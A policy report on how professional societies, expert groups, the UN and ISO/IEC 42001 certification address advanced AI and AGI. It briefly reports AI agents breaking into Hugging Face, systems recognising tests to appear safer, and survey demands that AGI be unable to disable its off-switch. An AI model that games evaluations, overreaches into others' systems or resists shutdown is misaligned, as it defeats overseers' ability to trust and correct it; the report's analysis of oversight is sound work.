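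In its recommendation most relevant to advanced AI, IEEE-USA asks the government to develop ways of identifying features of AI systems that could cause current tests to mislead officials or the public about the risk of deployment. One such feature is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. A certificate or capability score means little if the system can do that, so most other proposals in this field depend on this work. The statement does not specify which agency should do it or by when.

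The statement is specific only about who must act, which is always the government. It sets no dates and leaves the balance between voluntary guidance and binding law to be decided case by case, so a government could agree with all of it without passing any law. It recommends guidance where flexibility matters and law "when enforcement is prized".

In June 2023, ACM's Technology Policy Council published principles for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The principles are in places more demanding than IEEE-USA's position. Under them, no high-risk system should operate without adequate safeguards, including a human in the loop and a clear consensus among those affected that its benefits will substantially outweigh the harm. Providers should also keep public records of their systems' errors. The principles don't specify who has to agree, and a literal requirement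 of consensus would make an AGI very hard to release, because some of those affected would be bound to object.

In July 2023, after two widely signed public appeals had warned of catastrophe from AI, BCS published an open letter stating that AI is not an existential threat to humanity and will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. More than 1,300 people signed the letter, which called for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation.

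The letter is consistent with BCS's campaign for registration, since ordinary harms such as a wrongful benefit decision are enough to justify professional standards. Its main claim, that "AI is not an existential threat", is harder to defend because it is a prediction about systems that nobody had built, and the letter was too short to include evidence. A more cautious claim, that existing systems posed no such threat and that fear of one was distracting attention from present harms, would have supported the same recommendations while committing BCS to much less.

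### What AI researchers told AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel in 2008 and 2009 to discuss the distant future of AI. The panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion" but recommended more research on verifying how complex systems behave. A new presidential panel of 24 researchers reported in March 2025 on 17 topics, including AGI. According to AAAI (2025), the findings are the panel members' opinions. Members of the team discussed AGI again that December in the first of a series of video discussions, published in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

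The panel also surveyed AAAI's community and received 475 responses. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53 percent were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, posted on an internet forum, reported that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy-seven percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

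In the same survey, about 82 percent of respondents thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it, but about 70 percent opposed a proposal to halt AGI research until such systems can be fully controlled.

The answers on ownership and halting are more compatible than they seem, because someone can think that AGI is a long way off, that research should continue, and that no company should own the result. The level of support for public ownership is still remarkable, because the idea goes far beyond anything the societies have formally recommended. IEEE-USA, for instance, wants more investment in a competitive domestic industry. Public ownership of a company's most valuable asset would require legislation, compensation and a decision about which public would own it, and respondents did not commit to any of these by answering the survey.

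Respondents chose whether to take part in the survey and which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, so the percentages on AGI probably do not describe all 475 respondents either. Only about 90 worked mainly in corporate research, where most of the largest models come from. The survey therefore cannot support a claim about the whole profession, such as The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

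The survey result on scaling is also becoming outdated, because respondents answered by early 2025, before the rapid gains on the ARC Prize's newest test. Those gains do not prove the respondents wrong, because newer models also depend on changes in training method, and it is debatable whether those changes count as scaling up the approaches of 2025. But a government should not plan as if three quarters of AI researchers still hold the same view.

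### Which documents name AGI, and why most do not

| Document | Mainly addressed to | Names AGI? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Code, 2018 | Computing professionals | No | Up to expulsion, for members |
| JSAI guidelines, 2017 | Members and AI systems | No | None stated |
| ACM generative AI principles, 2023 | Lawmakers and AI providers | No | None |
| BCS open letter, 2023 | Government and the public | No, but it denies an existential threat | None |
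| IEEE-USA position, 2023 | United States government | No | None |
| AAAI panel report, 2025 | Researchers, policymakers and the public | Yes, in its own chapter | None |

BCS comes closest to explaining why it leaves out the term AGI, since it rejects the fear that usually leads people to discuss it. IEEE-USA gives no reason. It defines AI systems broadly and asks for rules that cover "current and future systems", which may have made a separate category for AGI seem unnecessary. However, its definition refers to "human-defined objectives", so, like the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it fits poorly when a system replaces those objectives with its own.

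Critics outside the societies have given a more pointed reason for avoiding the term. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of an AI Now Institute report on the AI industry, argues that the mythology around AGI hides how shallow today's models are. Companies can dismiss a model's persistent faults as temporary because AGI, by definition, will have overcome them. On this view, a society that writes rules for AGI helps to advertise it. The danger is real, but societies could reduce it by defining AGI carefully and setting a measurable threshold, and avoiding the term does nothing to prepare for the possibility that the companies are right.

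The ACM Code does not mention AGI, but the omission matters little because the duty to reassess an unpredictable system applies whatever the system is called. The omission matters more in advice to governments, which have to decide whether the most capable models need different rules. ACM's generative AI principles partly address this by suggesting a hierarchy of risk levels, with unacceptable risk at the top, but they leave lawmakers to decide where a system of human-level ability would belong.

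## Expert initiatives: the Asilomar principles and the proposed UN convention

Computing societies mostly avoid the term AGI, but some looser groups of experts have addressed very advanced AI. In 2017, attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 short principles, which fit on one page and set up no institution. By contrast, the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, has worked since 2023 on a plan for national AGI licences, a United Nations convention and possibly a new UN agency.

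### Drafting by survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, organised the Asilomar conference in January 2017. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), its staff first reviewed reports on AI and listed the opinions they found. They reduced the list to draft principles by looking for overlaps, then surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the new list, added principles and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. The guests then gave their opinion of every version in a final survey, and at least 90 percent of them supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

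The 90 percent threshold is higher than the 75 percent IEEE requires for a standard, but FLI chose whom to invite, and a threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone could object to. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, calling the meeting a standard-setting exercise "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

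Five of the principles concern research and thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy and shared prosperity. The last five, on "longer-term issues", are the ones most relevant to AGI. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017):

- Capability caution (19): because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
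- Importance (20): advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth and deserves care and resources to match.
- Risks (21): planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the expected impact, especially for catastrophic or existential risks.
- Recursive self-improvement (22): strict safety and control measures must apply to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity.
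- Common good (23): people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

Even people who signed the capability caution principle disagreed about it. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed that scientists shouldn't make unjustified assumptions, but he feared that readers would take the principle to mean superhuman AI was imminent. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who also sat on IEEE's AGI committee, replied in effect that computer scientists normally plan for the worst case, and that nobody would be worse off if it never came. Weld's concern was about emphasis, and the principle has held up well. The 2024 IEEE white paper made the kind of assumption the principle warns against when it set AGI aside, partly because progress had supposedly stalled.

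The self-improvement principle comes closest to a rule because it uses "must" and describes a recognisable kind of system. But it covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves, so a company could argue that it never intended its system to do so. It also does not specify who applies the control measures or how strict they have to be. The common good principle, which IEEE's committee had adopted in similar words a month earlier, is even harder to apply. No company has said what it would do differently to follow the words about "one state or organization" literally.

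### California's endorsement and the argument over norms

The principles have 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. FLI also reported endorsements from research leaders at OpenAI, Facebook and Apple.

In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a California State Assembly member, introduced a resolution to endorse the Asilomar principles. According to the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), the Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate passed it on 30 August. It expresses the legislature's support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, and requires nothing of developers. Kiley told Kayla Nick-Kearney of Techwire that he had used the resolution to start a dialogue and put the issues "on people's radar".

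Legislators tried to renew the endorsement in 2023. The Assembly voted 74 to 0 in favour, but the last action recorded for the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) is a referral to a Senate committee. AGORA's policy database entry, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), labels the resolution as enacted, which the legislative record does not support. The resolution's only instruction is for the chief clerk to send copies to the author.

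An obvious objection to the Asilomar principles is that principles without a means of enforcement change little. The Future of Life Institute partly conceded this in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), saying that they "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations", but it argued that they establish shared values on which policymakers and researchers can build. Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work, thought new norms were needed to counteract "dangerous race dynamics".

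The best precedent for that reply comes from biology. In 1975 scientists met at the same conference centre and agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The next year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines requiring similar precautions in the laboratories it funded. These norms became rules only because a public funder had the power to impose them. In AI, private companies pay for most of the leading work, so no funder has comparable influence.

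California's record gives little support to the norm-building argument. Staff of the California State Assembly described the 2023 text as "virtually identical" to the first, so after five years legislators were repeating their endorsement instead of building on it. The state has since passed binding AI laws, including the one on liability for autonomous harm, but it would be hard to show that any of them resulted from the resolution.

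More than 100 experts used the same format in April 2026, when they met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate set of principles, which the conference's secretariat adopted based on those discussions.

### The Millennium Project's survey

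To study mechanisms for governing AGI, The Millennium Project first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts. It then used their answers to design a Delphi study, a structured survey in which participants see each other's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Participants could return as often as they liked between 15 November and 31 December 2023, rather than answering in rounds as in a traditional Delphi study. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results.

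338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. About 39 percent of participants were from Europe and 3 percent from Africa. They included Stuart Russell and Marina Cortês, the chair of IEEE's P3395 project, along with futurists, consultants, officials and two science fiction authors. The Millennium Project wanted this breadth because a treaty also needs lawyers and diplomats. But with such a broad group, the results measure what people interested in the subject found attractive, which may differ from what engineers could build.

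The first six questions covered 41 possible rules and design features, which the Millennium Project ranked by the share of respondents who gave each a 9 or 10, the highest ratings. The top-ranked requirement, at 75 percent, was that an AGI must be unable to disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. A rule that an AGI must always identify itself as AI ranked second, at 74 percent.

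Support was generally lower for the institutions that would have to check these things. It was 47 percent for unannounced inspections by authorised third parties, 40 percent for giving a UN agency access to an AGI's code, and 39 percent for national licensing procedures. Support was higher, at 60 percent, for Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one respondent pointed out that Asimov invented the laws as a plot device and kept showing how they fail. That result is a good reason not to treat a high score as technical advice.

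The next five questions asked how effective different models of global governance would be.

| Model | Rated high or very high | Rated low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 90 of 179 (50%) | 35 (20%) |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to existing bodies such as ITU | 85 of 184 (46%) | 45 (24%) |
| AGI that nobody owns, emerging from many developers | 84 of 187 (45%) | 46 (25%) |
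| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 of 180 (42%) | 64 (36%) |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow and general AI | 78 of 190 (41%) | 49 (26%) |

The Millennium Project gives 51 and 47 percent for the first two models because it added rounded figures. No model won a clear majority, and the gaps between models are small given that the respondents were volunteers. A UN agency did about as well as its near opposite, an AGI without an owner. The survey therefore shows interest in a UN agency but no strong mandate for one. The supervised chip centres drew the most opposition, perhaps because they would require governments and companies to give up equipment they already have.

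### How a licence would work

Suppose a Canadian company builds an AGI and wants to sell access to it. Under the scheme in the survey, it would apply to a Canadian authority for a licence. Independent auditors would check its evidence that the system is safe and conforms to recognised values, and would examine the training data for bias. Once the company was licensed, authorised outsiders could arrive unannounced to test whether it still met the terms. Customers would keep a log of their use, like an aircraft's flight recorder.

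The UN agency would mainly certify that Canada's national licensing procedure was good enough, although it might also check the company's code at random. One respondent warned that some countries could find this difficult to accept and suggested giving national authorities access to the code and having them report to the UN.

A company that failed the audit could lose its licence, but it is much less clear what would happen to a country whose procedure failed. The Millennium Project suggested that the agency might work with governments to intercept chip deliveries and regulate the electricity use of "serious repeat offenders". A government that wanted to protect its leading company could refuse to cooperate.

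The licensing scheme has two gaps. Auditors would have to examine the training data before the authority granted a licence, so a company could apparently finish training an AGI without a licence. The questions on licensing also concerned only nonmilitary systems. Several respondents objected to exempting military systems, and one expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research.

Others doubted the audit itself. One called "safety" too vague and proposed starting with red lines, such as a system copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Another warned that compulsory registration would lead developers to work in secret, and preferred to offer early access to the best chips to those who agreed to monitoring. This incentive might attract a small laboratory but would matter little to a company that already buys the best chips.

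The survey's definition of AGI is a further difficulty, because it required a system to be able to edit its own code, act autonomously, and solve new problems at least as well as people. A company could avoid the licence by blocking its system from editing its own code, however capable the system was otherwise.

### The report to the Council of Presidents

The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly is an association of former presidents of the UN General Assembly and has no formal power over the UN. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) likened it to Britain's House of Lords, which has more power because it can delay bills. Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* overstated the authority of the Council's report on AGI by attributing it to the UN itself.

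The Council convened a panel under Jerome Glenn, the Millennium Project's chief executive. Its members included Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI. The panel published its report on 28 May 2025 and submitted it to the General Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The panel thought AGI might emerge within the decade and asked for a session of the General Assembly to discuss four proposals.

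The first is a global observatory to track AGI research and warn member states of dangers. It could not inspect anyone unless states gave it that right, so it would have to rely on publications and what companies chose to share. It could have warned governments about published test results, but probably not about an incident that a company had not yet noticed, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

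The second is an international system of best practices and certification. Certifiers would verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive, and that its developer works securely. The panel did not settle whether certification would be compulsory or who would pay for it. A larger problem is the panel's own assessment, repeated for the Council by Glenn (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence*, that leading developers have "no viable proposal so far" for preventing AGI's risks with high confidence. An honest certifier would then have to refuse every applicant, so compulsory certification would amount to a ban, while a lenient certifier would give buyers false assurance.

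The third proposal is a framework convention. States would first sign a treaty with general objectives and then negotiate protocols with specific duties, which each state could join or decline. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The method allows states to start before they agree on details, but it also lets them stop after the first step. For AGI, the contents of the protocols, including inspections and penalties, are still undecided. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that an earlier letter had asked for a convention with one section on narrow AI and another on general AI.

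The last and most cautious proposal is for a study of whether a UN AGI agency would be feasible. It leaves open everything that would determine how strong the agency would be, such as whether its inspectors could enter a data centre without the host government's consent.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Supporters of an agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Glenn argued in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led the Cold War rivals to make agreements, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world may need something like the IAEA. One survey respondent said that governments could restrict what is needed to build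 an AGI, as they restrict uranium enrichment.

Sceptics in the survey were too harsh in replying that the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but today only nine do. Treaties and inspections probably helped, though they were not the only reason.

A better objection is that nuclear material is physical and inspectors can weigh it. Inspectors could also count the chips in the largest AI data centres, which are hard to hide, but they could not tell from the count whether the chips were training an AGI or serving an ordinary chatbot. Once trained, the system is a file that a thief can copy, unlike a bomb. Inspection would therefore work best before and during training, the stage that the licensing scheme seems to leave out.

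The IAEA is also a weaker legal model than its reputation suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AGI agency on the same terms would inspect the countries least likely to build AGI and exempt the United States and China. The panel itself considered AGI far more complex to manage than nuclear systems, and in the 2024 survey only 28 percent gave the highest rating to learning from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties.

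Another respondent preferred a civil aviation model, which is closer to what the Millennium Project designed. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each government supervises its airlines, while governments license pilots and aircraft. The agency cannot ground a plane, but other countries can refuse to let a badly supervised airline land. Similarly, countries could close their markets to AGI systems from places without a certified procedure. That could hurt a company that sells abroad, but not a government that builds an AGI for its own use.

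### What the UN has done instead

As of October 2026, the General Assembly does not appear to have held a special session on AGI or started negotiating a convention. In his slides for the Council that May, Glenn still listed a request for the session as a matter "for discussion". He also listed a draft treaty that FLI was working on, a resolution to create a group of willing states for the feasibility study, and model legislation for national licences. A majority of UN members can call a special session, but the session's resolutions would normally be recommendations.

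Member states had meanwhile chosen a milder course, establishing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution of 26 August 2025. The United Nations described the panel as the first global scientific body on the subject. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 (UN News, 2026), and Bengio became co-chair with journalist Maria Ressa. They presented a preliminary report before an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

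The panel partly does the job of the proposed observatory, since it collects evidence and gives it to every government. But AGI is not among the seven domains listed in UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). In a message that Glenn included in his slides, Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI, though one group covered misalignment. He wrote that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. They were willing to mention deception by AI systems, but ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry resisted describing loss of control as a plausible consequence, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation.

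Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel*, an opinion piece, called the panel an abacus and preferred Glenn's proposals. That criticism is unfair because the panel was created to summarise science. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments meant to limit the UN's role in the panel to administrative and logistical support, which suggests little support for a UN agency with inspectors.

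An earlier advisory body considered such an agency in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), under the heading "An international AI agency?", but did not recommend founding one at the time. The report also provides the best argument for working through the UN, which is that 118 countries took part in none of the international AI governance efforts it sampled, while only seven took part in all of them.

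### A council without a treaty and a call for prohibition

The World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, has a council on AGI. The Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* describes the network the council belongs to as a "time-bound think-tank". Bengio chairs the council with Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the council published five papers with advice for governments, companies and researchers.

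Glenn's panel wanted states to create institutions, whereas this council mostly recommends steps that existing institutions can take now. Its paper on timelines advises policymakers to prepare for several scenarios instead of trying to predict when AGI will arrive. Another argues that progress may show up in hacking ability before benchmarks. If so, an observatory could track hacking ability even without an agreed definition of AGI.

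Bengio signed the Asilomar principles, sat on Glenn's panel, and co-chairs both the UN panel and the Forum's council. Tallinn's institute ran the Asilomar conference and is drafting a treaty. Because these initiatives share people and organizers, their agreement is weaker evidence of expert consensus than agreement among the same number of independent initiatives would be.

FLI also took the most restrictive position. In October 2025 it called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). In an FLI poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent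 wanted superhuman AI banned or suspended until proven safe.

This was a considerable change from 2017, when FLI accepted superintelligence as long as it served everyone. The statement calls for developers to stop, which is clearer guidance than the common good principle gives. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Despite SiliconANGLE's headline, it does not mention AGI. A company could build a system that matches people at most intellectual work without violating the proposed ban, which would apply only if that system or its makers went on to build something far more capable.

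## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI developers

Glenn's panel asked for an international system to certify AGI. Several companies that hope to build AGI already hold a more modest certification, to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as a management system standard, which sets out how an organisation must run its AI work but not how its AI systems must behave. An auditor certifies a developer by examining its procedures and records, and may never have used one of its models.

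### How a company gets a certificate

According to Schellman, a company that audits and certifies organisations, the requirements an AI developer must meet to be certified are in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001.

Under clause 4, the developer defines the scope of its management system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells its customers that this decision is theirs. The developer could include everything from the first training run to customer support, or only its chat app. The software company ServiceNow limits its certificate to the management system supporting its ServiceNow AI products. A narrow scope makes the audit easier because the auditor has no reason to examine anything outside it.

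The developer's top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Under clause 6, the company carries out two assessments. The risk assessment covers anything that could keep the company from meeting its aims for AI, such as a model that leaks customers' data. The company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, including people who never use the product. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact. ITU describes ISO/IEC 42005 as an eight-step method. A company can earn the certificate without following either guidance standard.

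Next, the developer chooses controls, or measures to reduce the risks it found. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine categories, according to Openlayer, a software vendor. They include release criteria, event logs and a way for staff to report concerns. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, but the developer must compare its choices with the list and explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each control. Managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

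Once the management system is running, the developer audits itself. Employees can do this as long as they are impartial, so they normally can't audit their own work. Top management reviews the results at planned intervals, and the developer corrects any failures to meet the requirements.

An outside certifier comes in only after the developer has set up its management system. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the system's documents and design, then returns to check whether it works in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year in between. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

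### Accreditation and recognition abroad

The developer chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. To counteract this, an accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has accredited several certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, including Schellman and Coalfire.

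Certifiers of all management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets competence requirements for auditors of AI management systems. An auditor who knows only information security might accept a thin report on a model's abilities without noticing what is missing. The standard also sets rules for calculating the length of an audit, which make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering very short ones. AWS and Anthropic received their first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates at least six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

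ANAB belongs to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), whose members evaluate one another so that they can trust each other's work. According to AWS, every country with an IAF member recognises Schellman's certificates as valid. A buyer in Brazil can therefore rely on an American audit and look up certificates such as Google's in a public database. But this arrangement does not oblige governments to accept a certificate as proof of compliance with their laws. In the EU, for example, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A company's certification also does not extend to its customers, and AWS warns its own customers of this.

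When EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google Cloud's quality management under the older ISO 9001 standard, it noted that auditors examine only samples and that the certificate is therefore "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 follow the same general rules and also rely on samples, so the same caution applies to them.

### What the large developers have certified

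The published scopes differ a good deal:

- **Anthropic** received its certificate from Schellman in January 2025. The announcement by Anthropic (2025) refers to "our AI management system" without giving a scope. Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives no scope either.
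- **OpenAI** has the widest published scope. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, it covers the company's AI models and its products for both consumers and businesses, and applies to OpenAI as a producer of AI as well as a provider.
- **Google** has certified Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud. The list does not include Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.
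- **Microsoft** has certified Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's, as Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reported.
- **Amazon** first certified four AWS services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers.

In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an AI producer also designs and tests systems, so the scope of OpenAI's certification plausibly extends to work before release. It is still unclear whether the certification covers a model that OpenAI trains but never offers to anyone. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar gap.

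Outsiders would also have trouble checking OpenAI's claim. Its page shows an ISO/IEC 42001 badge but gives no certifier or date. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table showing which audits cover each product, has no column for the standard, and the overview in the *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates but not this one. These gaps don't show that the claim is false, but a certificate is more useful to the public when anyone can read its scope and expiry date.

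### When a certified developer finds a dangerous ability

*Frontier AI regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Leung and colleagues, 2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly in the most capable models. Suppose this happens to the 400-person developer, whose scope covers "the development and provision of language models". In March, a routine test shows that its unreleased model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants and write working attacks on them.

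| Part of the standard | What the developer has to do | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4.3, scope | Establish whether the management system covers the unreleased model | The wording of the scope |
| Clause 8.2, risk assessment | Repeat the assessment if the discovery is a significant change | The date, method and result |
| Clause 8.4, impact assessment | Consider the people who depend on the plants | A record of the assessment |
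| Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3, risk treatment | Choose controls and have managers accept the remaining risk | The plan, the statement of applicability and the managers' approval |
| Annex A, release | Apply its own release criteria, if it adopted this control | Evidence that the model met them |
| Clause 10.2, corrective action | Find and fix the cause if it broke a requirement | What the company changed, and whether it worked |

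The developer does all of this. It adds a filter that blocks questions about industrial software, its managers judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it releases the model in May. The auditor who makes the annual visit in November may not include this model in her sample. If she does, she will read the assessments and question the responsible manager, but the standard does not require her to try to bypass the filter. If the records are in order, the company keeps its certificate.

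Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 look for nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, and no requirement sets a maximum level of danger. A certified developer could therefore keep its certificate even if someone used its model to attack a waterworks. The attack might lead the certifier to make an extra visit, and the auditor would want to see that the developer had investigated and reassessed the risk. A developer with harmless models could lose its certificate for persistently failing to carry out internal audits.

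ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit both a bank that buys a chatbot and a laboratory that trains the most capable models in the world, and no single limit on danger would make sense for both. The records kept under the standard are useful because a manager who has signed a document accepting a risk to water plants cannot easily claim later that nobody knew about it.

A developer could make its certificate mean more by writing a limit into its own procedures, such as a rule against releasing any model that succeeds in more than one of 100 attacks on a simulated plant. An auditor could then check whether the developer had followed the rule. Leading developers' published safety frameworks already contain conditions for releasing or restricting models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international standards on risk management to find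 where they agree and diverge. But a developer could still change its limit. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of its certified procedures, an auditor could have checked in 2026 whether the right people had approved its removal, but not whether removing it was wise.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in October OpenAI was displaying the ISO/IEC 42001 badge. OpenAI does not say when it was certified, so it either kept an existing certificate after the attack or received one later. Neither would violate the standard, but a customer would be wrong to take the badge to mean that OpenAI had its agents under control.

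### Whether standards bodies should tackle frontier risks

A certificate provides little information about a model's dangers, but Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, advised ISO, IEC and ITU against trying to write stricter standards for the newest problems. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people who work for competing initiatives. Their test case was fairness in large language models.

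An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, by which time developers may have replaced the models it was written for. Members also have to agree on its contents, which is difficult when the research is unsettled. Researchers have tested ways to reduce bias in software that sorts people into groups, such as job applicants to interview or reject, but they agree much less about what would make a model's free text fair. Laws also conflict between countries. American regulators use a rule of thumb that hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate, and one interviewee said that deploying a standard built on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

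Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend dividing the work. Traditional standards bodies would do "trailing-edge" work, meaning general rules on processes and management for problems that experts already understand. Government AI safety institutes and industry consortia, which can move faster, would write "leading-edge" specifications, such as the tests for a particular kind of model. On this view, ISO/IEC 42001 is the kind of standard ISO and IEC should produce. Some interviewees also thought it made more sense to certify organisations than models, because a model can change soon after its audit and the certificate then loses its value.

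Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer bodies replace the traditional ones, as happened with the internet. But internet companies had to agree on technical rules or their computers could not connect, whereas a safety standard mostly protects other people, and a company that ignores it can still sell its product. Getting companies to adopt such standards takes outside pressure, and the traditional bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers. Roberts and Ziosi also doubted that faster procedures within ISO would be enough, because existing shortcuts are still slow for AI and leave less time to notice when a company is writing rules to suit itself.

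However, fairness is an odd stand-in for loss of control. People disagree deeply about what is fair, but hardly anyone wants a system that its operators cannot shut down, so the objection about conflicting values is much weaker for loss of control. The objection about missing knowledge is stronger, because nobody has shown how to keep a superhuman system corrigible. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their fairness case represents every problem in advanced AI.

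ITU gives a similar account of what it calls a "standardisation gap", but this adds little evidence because it cites Roberts and Ziosi for most of its points. It also presents one interviewee's complaint, about people Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards, as a general statement about how much time Big Tech staff spend on them. ITU's own contribution is to propose that ITU, ISO and IEC set up a joint group to prepare a list of risks, a reference design and a testing framework before formal drafting begins. ITU already uses this model, so it is not a neutral judge of it, but early preparation would at least shorten the formal stage.

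The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, shares the concern about speed. At a July 2025 meeting with the heads of several standards bodies, he called the typical development cycle for standards "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) supports acting early. It describes international standards as crucial to the safety of frontier AI everywhere and argues that the institutes should help write them because they have technical staff, a government mandate and the standing to bring people together. It considers three possible groups: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, those countries plus China, and a group open to the whole world.

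Waiting until a problem is well established before writing a standard works for fairness, because a company can correct a biased model after people complain. For loss of control, it could mean waiting for an accident that nobody can undo. But an early standard might lock in a poor test for years, and developers would pass it and call their systems safe.

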